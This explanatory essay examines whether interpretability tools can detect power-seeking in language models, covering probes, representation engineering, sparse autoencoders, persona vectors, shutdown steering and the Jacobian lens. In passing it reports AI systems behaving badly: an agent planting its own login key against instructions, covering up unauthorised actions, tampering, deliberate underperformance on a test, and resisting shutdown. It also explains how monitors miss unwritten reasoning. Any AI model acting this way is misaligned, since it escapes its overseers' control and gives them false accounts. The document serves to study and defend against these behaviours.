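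Their argument about compression is more precise. The parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, a reduction of at least a billion to one. If a summary that short captured what the model does, the model would not need to be so big. The details it leaves out will mostly be unusual cases, which are often where the risks arise.

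This is a stronger objection to seeking a complete explanation than to building a detector. A power-seeking detector only has to produce one number that goes up when the model is planning to gain power, which doesn't require explaining the model. The point about unusual cases still applies, because power-seeking is rare and researchers have to build a detector from the examples they have.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add a list of techniques that seemed promising and then disappointed. In 2020 researchers set some of a network's layers to random values and found that its saliency maps barely changed, so the maps can't have been showing much of what the network had learned. In 2021 a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when the researchers switched to another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind group spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter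 model Chinchilla did one narrow task, but the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. A detector of power-seeking would also have to work on new cases, where the last two techniques failed.

Sceptics describe the returns from interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". Many interpretability researchers would dispute that. One of them, Christopher Potts of Stanford, replied three months later in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He says that the number of success stories is rising fast, even though he and his colleagues are used to reactions that range from scepticism to dismissal.

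Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped to develop. This approach, which they call top-down, treats patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic unit and uses them to identify a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. In support, they point out that a model often keeps the same overall behaviour when someone removes entire layers, which suggests that single components matter less than how they are organised. They report that the approach has made models more honest and more robust to attack, and has edited their values.

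All of this still counts as interpretability, since they object to reverse-engineering models from the bottom up, not to looking inside them. Representation engineering also has to pass the same tests as any other method, including whether its directions capture the right concept. One reader of their article also worried that a direction might work only in some contexts and fail in ambiguous ones or where several agents are in conflict, which is where a safety team would most want it to work.

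Some developers rely heavily on behavioural evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. It also reports evidence that tests can be useful even when models recognise them. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the evaluation instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what the researchers expected. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still rank models even where the rates in tests didn't match those in real use.

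### Evidence that persuades other people

In the comments on Nanda's post, a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI systems points out that a developer who finds a deceptive model may need to convince other people that it is deceptive. The researcher doubts that anything other than the model's behaviour will convince them.

An example illustrates the likely reasoning. Suppose an auditor tells a company's executives that a power-seeking probe fired on 3 percent of a new model's tasks, and recommends delaying the release. The executives have to believe that the probe detects power-seeking before they will act on this. Anyone who would rather ship the model can object that the probe picks up talk of administrator rights, and the auditor will need a long technical argument to answer. The auditor would not need such an argument with a command log showing that the model planted its own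 login key after being told not to, since outsiders can read the log and try to reproduce the behavior.

Amodei expected the opposite. He wrote in 2025 that there was not yet any truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI, and that such evidence might make an industry slowdown possible. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun".

So far, events have fitted the behavioural argument better. The alarming evidence of 2026 was what models did, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the investigations, notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never occur in the 91-page report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But transcripts also have weaknesses. METR found small-scale tampering by the agents in about 7 percent of those it checked.

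Behaviour also doesn't establish an agent's motives. For example, we can't tell from the number of planted keys an agent takes whether it wants to survive or to make repairs.

The two kinds of evidence work better together. Researchers can use internal readings to form a hypothesis and then test it with a behavioural experiment that anyone can rerun. If a probe suggests that an agent adds the key in order to survive, they can change the prompt to say that the tests matter just as much but that nobody will terminate the agent for failing. The agent should then stop adding the key if it wanted to survive, but continue if it wanted to make repairs. Nanda and colleagues describe similar work on models that resist shutdown, in which they looked for the smallest prompt change that stops the behaviour.

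This does not cover every case, because a model might have a disposition that appears only when it has a real chance at lasting power, and nobody can safely stage that situation. People would then have to judge the internal evidence with little behavioral evidence to support it.

### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a shift similar to DeepMind's. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned towards work that should affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now prioritises monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on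 how models think and generalise.

One of Lindsey's main reasons is that models have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. His other main reason concerns models' written reasoning, which Nanda had called an easier gain. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This strengthens the case for examining models' internals, though it isn't evidence that the methods for doing so work.

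As a result, the dispute over reverse-engineering now matters much less. DeepMind and Anthropic now prioritize methods that work on a model's activations without a full account of its circuits, as Hendrycks and Hiscott had urged. *The Story So Far* (2026), an outside overview of the field, describes researchers giving up on a single master technique, "even if that technique was 'actually understanding things'". It also notes that a model that translates activations into English is itself a black box and tends to guess when it lacks the information.

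Amodei's target still applies after this change, because it concerns what the methods can detect, not how they do it. It is compatible with most of what Nanda says. A scan that found most kinds of problem in current models would meet the target but fall far short of providing a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda has corrected his post to acknowledge that Amodei never explicitly claimed interpretability was the only reliable path. As of December 2026, the deadline is between a few weeks and a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

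Amodei's proposals have since broadened. In 2025 he thought it made no sense to require companies by law to scan their models, since nobody could yet say what the law should ask for. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that by late 2026 he wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators with the access of employees. Anthropic was also assessing how significant algorithmic advances would affect its ability to monitor models before using those advances in training, and neither these assessments nor Amodei's newer proposals depend on interpretability alone.

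### Where the views part

The remaining disputes are mostly empirical, starting with whether power-seeking leaves a recognisable trace inside a model. Amodei assumes it does when he writes of catching models red-handed in power-hungry thoughts. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only "an assumption" that AI reasoning runs through specific processes a person could grasp. Their own method assumes less, but it still needs some pattern of activity that goes with power-seeking. If a model's power-seeking came from hundreds of unrelated habits, neither approach would find it.

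A trace could also exist without marking intent. Amodei needs one that does, because he found no evidence in 2025 of a general intent to gain power. People who want only an additional layer can accept a detector that responds to the topic of power-seeking, provided that someone takes the time to review what it flags.

The optimists have the most to prove about whether detectors carry over to new cases, because a checkup before release has to work on a model that did not exist when researchers built the checkup. Nanda and colleagues expect future models to differ in kind from today's, so they treat every current result as a proxy for the one they want. Hendrycks and Hiscott would point to BERT and Chinchilla as evidence that findings may not carry over.

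Internal methods will add more to what transcripts show if models write down less of their reasoning. In 2025 a sceptic could reasonably argue that reading the chain of thought took fewer resources and caught more. The trend Lindsey describes weakens that argument, but his team still has to show that internal monitors catch the cases that written reasoning no longer reveals.

There is less agreement about whether interventions work. Hendrycks and Hiscott say their approach can already edit a model's values. Anthropic had more mixed results with Claude Mythos Preview. According to a passage quoted in *The Story So Far*, suppressing the model's awareness that it was being tested had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The model may have had little more misbehaviour to reveal, or the suppression may not have fully worked.

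People also want different amounts of proof for different decisions. A safety team choosing which of a thousand transcripts to read can use a probe that is right a third of the time. A board deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model will want a demonstration that its own engineers can repeat. Nanda would want far more than that before trusting any method with a superintelligent system.

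## Is there an internal signal for power-seeking?

Language models contain patterns of activity that respond to power, and researchers have been able to find some of them since at least 2023. It is much less clear whether any of these patterns distinguishes a model that is seeking power from one that is reading about power or playing a character who wants it. Most of this doubt comes from how researchers find the patterns.

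### From prompts to a direction

The simplest method, difference of means, subtracts the average activation for neutral prompts from the average for prompts that involve power-seeking. The researcher records every activation at the same layer and token.

Suppose, for example, that the power-seeking prompts average (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the neutral ones average (0.1, 0.2, 0.0). The direction is the difference, $v$ = (0.8, 0, 0.4). Its second number is 0 because both sets have the same average there.

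A detector also needs a threshold. The power-seeking average scores 0.88 on $v$ and the neutral average scores 0.08, so the threshold can be set at the midpoint, 0.48. Suppose a new text produces the activation (0.5, 0.7, 0.3). Its score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52, which is above the threshold, so the detector flags the text.

The text could be an agent's plan to keep its administrator access or a history of military coups, since both could get the same score. If the first set of prompts was about taking control and the second was about cooking, the subtraction kept every difference between them, including topic, vocabulary, tone and perhaps intent. The 0.7 in the second position suggests that this text is unlike the prompts in either set, but $v$ gives that number no weight.

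### Logistic probes

A logistic probe learns its weights from labelled examples. It computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where

- $h$ is the activation;
- $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$;
- $b$ is a single number that shifts the threshold;
- $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability $p$ that the example involves power-seeking.

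Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the power-seeking examples and close to 0 for the neutral ones. With $w$ = (8, 0, 4) and $b$ = −4.8, the activation above gives $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 0.60. These weights are ten times $v$, so this probe flags the same texts as the first detector.

Trained weights usually differ from $v$ because they also depend on how the numbers vary together. Suppose longer prompts raise both the first and the second number. The second number is unrelated to power, but it can be used to estimate how much of the first is due to length, so the probe can give it a negative weight and cancel the effect. This improves detection, but $w$ now points partly along something unrelated to power, which could be a problem when using it to steer the model.

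Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression and difference of means on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave better detectors and difference of means gave better steering directions. The pattern reversed for sycophancy (deferring to a user's false belief). They attribute the reversal partly to the data, so a developer can't assume that the best method for deception will also be the best for power-seeking.

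Neither method avoids the problem with the history of coups. A logistic probe can pick up anything that correlates with the label it was trained on (*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 2026).

### Designing the contrast

Researchers can narrow down what a direction captures by making the two sets of prompts more alike. Bajwa and Poesio do this in their deception data, which follow a design by the evaluation group Apollo Research. They cut the last five words off a true statement, leaving for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They present this fragment as the assistant's reply, once after an instruction that describes the assistant as honest and once after an instruction that describes it as deceptive. They record activations only from the fragment, which is identical in both versions, so any difference comes from the instruction and not from the fragment's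 vocabulary. However, a model that follows an instruction to deceive may not be in the same internal state as one that decides to deceive by itself.

Their sycophancy data include a different safeguard. In 29 percent of the non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right. A probe that had only learned to recognise agreement would get these wrong.

The same safeguard would help with histories of coups. Suppose they make up half of the neutral prompts and have an average activation of (0.5, 0.7, 0.3). The neutral average becomes (0.3, 0.45, 0.15), the direction becomes (0.6, −0.25, 0.25) and the midpoint threshold is about 0.35. The history that previously scored 0.52 now scores 0.20, which is below the threshold, so the detector doesn't flag it. But this works only for the kinds of harmless text that the researcher thought to include.

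A search for a power-seeking signal could also fail because researchers read the activations at the wrong token. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to build directions that separate tests from real use, and read the activations at the last token of each prompt. In five of the six models, the directions worked best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and did little better than chance after that, so the researchers also tried averaging the scores over all the tokens.

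High accuracy can be misleading too. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the best probe was 97% accurate at predicting which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. A classifier given only labels, such as the type of instruction, and no activations was already 80% accurate. The activations therefore added 17 percentage points, whereas comparing the probe with a coin flip would suggest 47.

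The same work argues that we should expect to find a high-accuracy direction anyway, because a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference between them somewhere. This applies to power-seeking too. If an agent sometimes plants its own key and sometimes doesn't, and randomness in choosing the next word doesn't explain why, its activations must differ between the two cases by the time it writes the command. Finding that difference is not very informative unless it appears well before the act or carries over to other ways of gaining power.

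### Directions for power and morality

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for power directly. The paper, which Hendrycks co-authored, introduced the top-down approach he favours. In a variant of the method above, they subtract the activations within each pair of prompts, then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. They report that between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

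They built two kinds of direction for power. For the concept of power, they asked the model to consider the amount of power in scenarios that people had ranked by power, including military, economic and political power. The resulting directions were 72.5 percent accurate, the lowest figure among the five concepts they list, behind utility (81.0), morality (85.0), risk (90.7) and probability (92.6).

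A direction like this tracks how much power a scene contains, so it should respond to a general in a novel as readily as to an agent's own plans. Zou and colleagues found that a role-play contrast worked better for capturing the model's inclination to seek power. They told the model to pretend to be either "an ambitious, power-seeking" person or "a docile, power-aversive" one. This contrast is much like the one in the "power-seeking-inclination" prompts, so the resulting direction may also capture an acting style.

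Zou and colleagues found a version of this problem. Their indicators for immorality and power-seeking both rose while a model wrote about threatening children with a gun for money, but the immorality indicator also rose at the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They concede that it may not "reliably track intent, if one exists".

They also tested whether they could change a model's behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games that scores an agent's choices for power-seeking and immorality as well as for game points. They fine-tuned small add-on matrices that shift the model's activations towards or away from the trait, instead of adding a direction while the model ran. The results are averages over 30 games.

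| Model | Intervention | Game points | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | Towards the trait | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| | Away from the trait | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | Towards the trait | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| | Away from the trait | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Pushing away from the trait lowered the power score by 5 to 6 percent without hurting performance in the games. Pushing towards it barely changed the larger model's power score.

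This experiment is weaker evidence about power-seeking than it appears from the table, because the prompts used for the intervention always changed power-seeking and morality together. They contrasted a "power-seeking and immoral" character with a "power-aversive and moral" one, so the lower power scores could have come from a general shift towards good behaviour.

Zou and colleagues write that accurate readings from a direction show only a correlation. To show that the model uses the direction, researchers have to strengthen or suppress it and see whether behaviour changes. They can also remove the direction and then restore it to see whether performance falls and recovers. In Zou and colleagues' experiments on utility, the direction found by logistic regression gave the most accurate readings but had almost no effect on what the model wrote. For power, they reported the accuracy of the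 readings and the results of the games, but not the effects of removing and restoring the direction.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

All these methods require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders were meant to extract a model's concepts from its activations without researchers having to name them first.

The obstacle is superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts that Nanda gives as one reason for doubting evidence from inside a model. In a space of three numbers, only three directions can be at right angles to one another. But a space of several thousand numbers has room for many more than several thousand directions that are almost at right angles, and a network can use them to represent more concepts than it has numbers. Because these directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with one another. If the directions for two concepts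 overlap by 0.1, one concept at strength 3 adds 0.3 to the other's score. A network can tolerate this as long as only a few concepts are active at a time, but a researcher who reads a single direction gets a mixture of its concept and others that overlap with it.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

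$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

where

- $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation;
- $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\lVert d_i \rVert$ is its length;
- $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which the autoencoder computes from $x$ and sets to zero if the result is negative;
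- $b$ is a constant that the autoencoder learns;
- $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises active features.

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. It includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

The activation (0.5, 0.7, 0.3) shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose $b$ is zero and the dictionary contains a "seizing power" feature with direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) and a "historical narrative" feature with direction (0, 1, 0), both of length 1. With feature strengths of 0.58 and 0.7, the rebuilt activation is (0.464, 0.7, 0.348), the squared error is 0.0036, and the penalty is 1.28$\lambda$. Leaving out the second feature would reduce the penalty by 0.7$\lambda$ but increase the error by 0.49, so it would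 lower the total only if $\lambda$ is above 0.7.

A researcher who saw this breakdown would know that the text was a history and that it was about power, which they could not tell from the single score of 0.52. The autoencoder produces only numbered directions, which people or other language models label by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly.

### Power-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet

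In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. The largest is evidently the source of Amodei's figure of more than 30 million, but only about 12 million of its features, or 35 percent, were ever active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. A search through the features would miss anything encoded in the remaining variance, which was up to 35 percent. Templeton and colleagues also believe they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

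Several of the features they found concern power. They include

- treacherous turns, in which someone betrays others after gaining the upper hand;
- biding time and hiding strength;
- influence and manipulation;
- secrecy;
- AI systems that improve themselves.

The texts that activate these features most strongly are mostly about people. The "treacherous turns" feature responds to a complaint that a platform introduces advertising after becoming dominant, and to a warning that a prosecutor may go back on a deal after a confession. "Biding time" responds to a text about a man who waits nearly ten years for revenge, and "influence" responds to advice on winning a man's heart through his stomach. The features are abstract enough to respond to texts that share few words, such as those about the platform and the prosecutor, but each one clearly represents a topic.

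The researchers' search method helps explain this. They mainly ran prompts about the concept they wanted and looked for features that became active. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, on themes such as AIs that pretend to be good. This kind of search finds features that respond to text about treachery, whether or not the model is planning any.

Some of the features can affect behaviour as well as register a topic. When the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. This doesn't show that the feature drives secretive behaviour when nobody intervenes.

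Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warn against reading too much into their results. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They also say that the existence of such features is unsurprising, because the training text is full of betrayals and killer robots, and that they have not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

In one of their simplest experiments, they asked Claude questions about itself, such as how it was doing, and removed the features that also responded to a question about the weather. The remaining features included one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. A detector that raised an alarm whenever this feature was active would have flagged a harmless conversation. They point out that a model may use a feature for harmful AI when it explains that it is trained to be harmless.

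### Autoencoders against simple probes

Templeton and colleagues also compared their features with simpler directions they found by subtracting activations for the same few examples. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as expected. They claimed only that features might have an advantage over simple methods when there are very few examples.

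With more data, however, sparse autoencoders have done worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. This helps explain why the team turned away from autoencoders.

Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simple methods gave no consistent improvement. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines also outperformed sparse autoencoders on a steering benchmark. Potts, who defended the field against its sceptics, co-wrote that paper.

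But one contributor to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, an online discussion of the second of these studies, notes that the results matter little to someone who only wants autoencoders for discovering features that nobody thought to look for. Another objection in the discussion is that testing every task at the same layer is unfair, because autoencoders may suffer more than simple probes when the layer is wrong.

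The first argument is somewhat persuasive for power-seeking. If a model accumulated influence in an unusual way, nobody could write contrasting prompts for it in advance, but an autoencoder might still have a feature for it. But once researchers know what they are looking for, the evidence favours a simple probe.

### Persona vectors

Newer work has made simple directions easier to produce. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer supplies only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure then produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without, and the vector is the difference between their means. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or add or subtract it to change the trait.

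The arithmetic is the same as in the three-number example, but now nobody has to write the prompts by hand, so anyone could type in "tends to seek power" and get a vector. The textbook also describes later work that extracted ten vectors for the Big Five personality traits, one for each end of each trait.

Automatically extracting a vector from a description of power-seeking does not establish what the vector represents. The procedure may elicit only the speech of an ambitious character, and an agent that quietly keeps a login key might never sound like that. A persona vector is still well suited to studying a model's disposition, because a developer can track whether it grows stronger during training.

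### Shutdown and self-preservation

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) deals with freedom from shutdown, which is closer to power-seeking than most targets. The model is tiny by current standards, with 0.8 billion parameters. It answers questions about a simulated process with either STOP, which accepts a shutdown, or KEEP, which leaves the process running.

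Davaripour finds the direction using gradients instead of subtracting activations. Just before the model answers, it has a score for each option, and the gradient of KEEP's score minus STOP's score shows how a small change to each number in the activation would change that difference. Averaging these gradients over 24 shutdown scenarios gives a direction that runs from accepting shutdown to avoiding it. This ties the direction to the model's own choice between the options, an advantage over contrasts based on topic or role-play. However, the intervention had a very small effect. It changed KEEP to STOP in two of 192 new scenarios, and in each of those only for one order of the answers. Davaripour notes that separating the effect of the direction from the benefit of trying several strengths would require a comparison method with the same number of attempts.

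A separate classifier determines when to intervene. It caught 75 percent of the shutdown scenarios, and 90 percent of the scenarios it flagged were about shutdown. The classifier was trained to recognise scenarios about shutdown, including the shutdown of some other process. It does not detect whether the model is trying to avoid being shut down. Davaripour himself says that a preference for KEEP does not show a motive or a desire for self-preservation.

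Better data on self-preservation are scarce. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two behavioural studies and finds weak positive evidence in both. One study tested 16 models in scenarios where a model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action, and models sometimes reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than about their own survival. According to the review, the evidence from both studies can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler patterns triggered by the scenarios. Neither study tested resource acquisition or other subtle strategies. A probe trained on these transcripts would have the same ambiguity, because nobody knows which transcripts to label as genuine self-preservation.

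### Deception and harmfulness as stand-ins

Little of this research targets power-seeking itself. Zou and colleagues built directions for it in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues found related features in 2024. The 2026 work includes a set of role-play prompts and Davaripour's experiment on shutdown. Most careful comparisons of methods use other targets. Bajwa and Poesio studied deception, high stakes and sycophancy, while Smith and colleagues studied harmful requests.

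This is partly because researchers can produce a lie whenever they want by changing a fact, and anyone can check the label. Power-seeking is rarer and, as the grading of *SysAdmin* showed, harder to label.

Results on the stand-ins are some evidence of how well the methods work. If simple probes beat autoencoders at detecting harmful intent, they may well do so for power-seeking too. But success with a stand-in doesn't show that power-seeking has a signal of its own. The harmful intent that Smith and colleagues detected was the user's, whereas a power-seeking detector has to detect something about the model.

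Deception is closer to power-seeking, because a model that seeks power may need to hide it. But deception corresponds to only one of the five kinds of behaviour in *SysAdmin*, strategic concealment. If an agent adds its own login key and lists the change in its report, it has kept unauthorised access without deceiving anyone, so even a perfect lie detector would miss it.

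## Reading what a model does not say

Researchers can build a probe only for a concept they have chosen in advance, and they have few good examples of power-seeking to build one from. They could instead read a model's reasoning and see whether an aim to gain power appears in it. The chain of thought is the easiest part to read because it is already in words. But it helps only if it includes the reasoning that matters, in a form people can follow.

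### How far to trust written reasoning

A model often benefits from writing its reasoning down, because its layers can carry out only so many steps before each token, and a written intermediate result lets it continue from there. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, argues that this pushes models to use the chain of thought, especially on the hardest tasks. It adds that larger models can do more before each token, so they could leave the most worrying steps unwritten.

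OpenAI and several universities tested whether models can deliberately control their written reasoning. *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (Shivam, 2026) describes their benchmark of more than 13,000 tasks. In each task, a model must solve a problem while controlling how its reasoning looks, for example by avoiding a certain word. Across 13 models, the share of reasoning traces that complied ranged from 0.1 percent, for DeepSeek R1, to 15.4 percent. Some models acknowledged the rule and then used the forbidden word anyway. Larger models complied slightly more often, and telling a model that it was being evaluated could raise its compliance modestly.

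These results are reassuring about deliberate disguise, at least for models of early 2026 (the newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.2). They provide little evidence about omission, because a model that can't reword its reasoning on request may still skip a step that it doesn't need to write. The later findings that Lindsey cites are less reassuring, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor and Claude Mythos 5.2 was skilled at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

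Neither finding shows a model hiding a plan, but a plan to keep access may be short. An agent only has to recognise that access will be useful later, notice that it is already editing the list of authorised keys, and add its own key. Current models can do about that much reasoning without writing it out, at least in arithmetic, as an example below shows.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text can be hard to use. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that words such as "watchers" and "marinade" were heavily overrepresented in reasoning traces, often with unclear meanings. One model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of those to wrong ones.

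### The Jacobian lens

An older tool, the logit lens, skips a model's later layers and converts an earlier layer's activations directly into token scores, using the step the model normally applies after its last layer. This works fairly well near the end of the network but poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace that assumption with a measurement. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation would change what the model says, now or later in the text. They build it as follows:

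1. They run the model on a text and choose a layer and a position.
2. They compute how much each number in the final layer's activation would change if each number in the chosen activation changed slightly. They do this for the chosen position and the positions after it. The resulting table of derivatives is called a Jacobian.
3. They average these tables over many positions and 1,000 texts.
4. To read a new activation, they multiply it by the averaged table, apply the model's usual last step and list the tokens with the highest scores.

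In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where

- $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activation at $t$ or a later position $t'$;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and texts;
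- norm rescales the result, $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose that raising the first number in an activation by 0.01 raises the score for "access" by 0.03 in one text and 0.01 in another, and lowers it by 0.01 in a third. The derivatives are 3, 1 and −1, which average 1. If the averages for the second and third numbers are 0 and 2, the activation (0.5, 0.7, 0.3) gives "access" a score of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, ignoring the rescaling. The lens computes such a score for every token and ranks the tokens by score.

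The averaging matters because a derivative from a single text mixes the model's general disposition to output words about a concept with how the concept is used in that text.

### What the Jacobian lens picks up

The best evidence comes from changing the activations that the lens reads and checking whether the model's answer changes too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens readout at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

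Swapping the intermediate concept takes effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it, which counts against the objection that the "spider" component already contains some "8".

Intermediate steps are easiest to see in arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 wrote only the answer, 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top rank first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers.

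The model can also represent one topic internally while writing about another. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top token across a range of layers, although the sentence didn't mention fruit. This experiment is their closest analogue to an agent typing routine commands while thinking about its own access.

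It also shows how a power-seeking detector could raise false alarms. Telling the model to ignore a concept also brought the concept into the readout, though less often, and merely mentioning it could do so almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. If "control" ranks highly while an agent reads a security policy, the policy alone may explain the ranking.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens picks out a kind of shared working memory, which they call the J-space. At any point it consists of a few strongly active token directions, usually no more than 25, and it accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. Yet a model's ability to report a concept depends heavily on it. The researchers asked a model to think of an item in some category, then swapped in another. When they swapped only the part of the concept inside the J-space, the new item entered the model's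 top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the much larger remainder.

### Where the Jacobian lens is blind

Much of what a model does bypasses this working memory. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width, yet no number for the width appeared in the readout unless someone asked for it or the task needed it for a further step. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still interacted normally when researchers kept it from using the J-space, but it lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

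If this is right, an agent that deliberately works out why it should keep a login key ought to leave some trace in the lens, while an agent that adds the key by reproducing a familiar setup recipe may leave none. This difference may not reliably separate dangerous agents from harmless ones, because training could turn a strategy that once took deliberation into an equally dangerous habit.

The lens can also output only single tokens. No single token means "keep this access after the job is finished", and a readout of "power" could refer to electricity. The J-lens did much worse than elsewhere when an auditing agent used it to investigate reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The invited review suggests this limit may be the reason, since "reward" is ambiguous on its own.

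Readouts from models with planted flaws are somewhat encouraging. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The review does not find this particularly impressive, because that kind of misalignment, in its view, probably has a prominent direction that is easy to find. In a model trained to cater to the biases of the system that graded it, "reward" and "bias" appeared, which the review finds very impressive. However, it cautions that planting a flaw can make the flaw more prominent in a model's processing than it would be in an ordinary model.

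The reviewer and two junior researchers also replicated several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer concluded that the lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and asked for more data on false positives. One reader replied with some, from a test of whether a published lens could detect when a smaller Qwen model silently followed hints. The reader fixed the analysis in advance. On new data, the lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that only weighs the words in the transcript. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set for counting it as an improvement, so in this test the lens did not clearly add to what the transcript showed.

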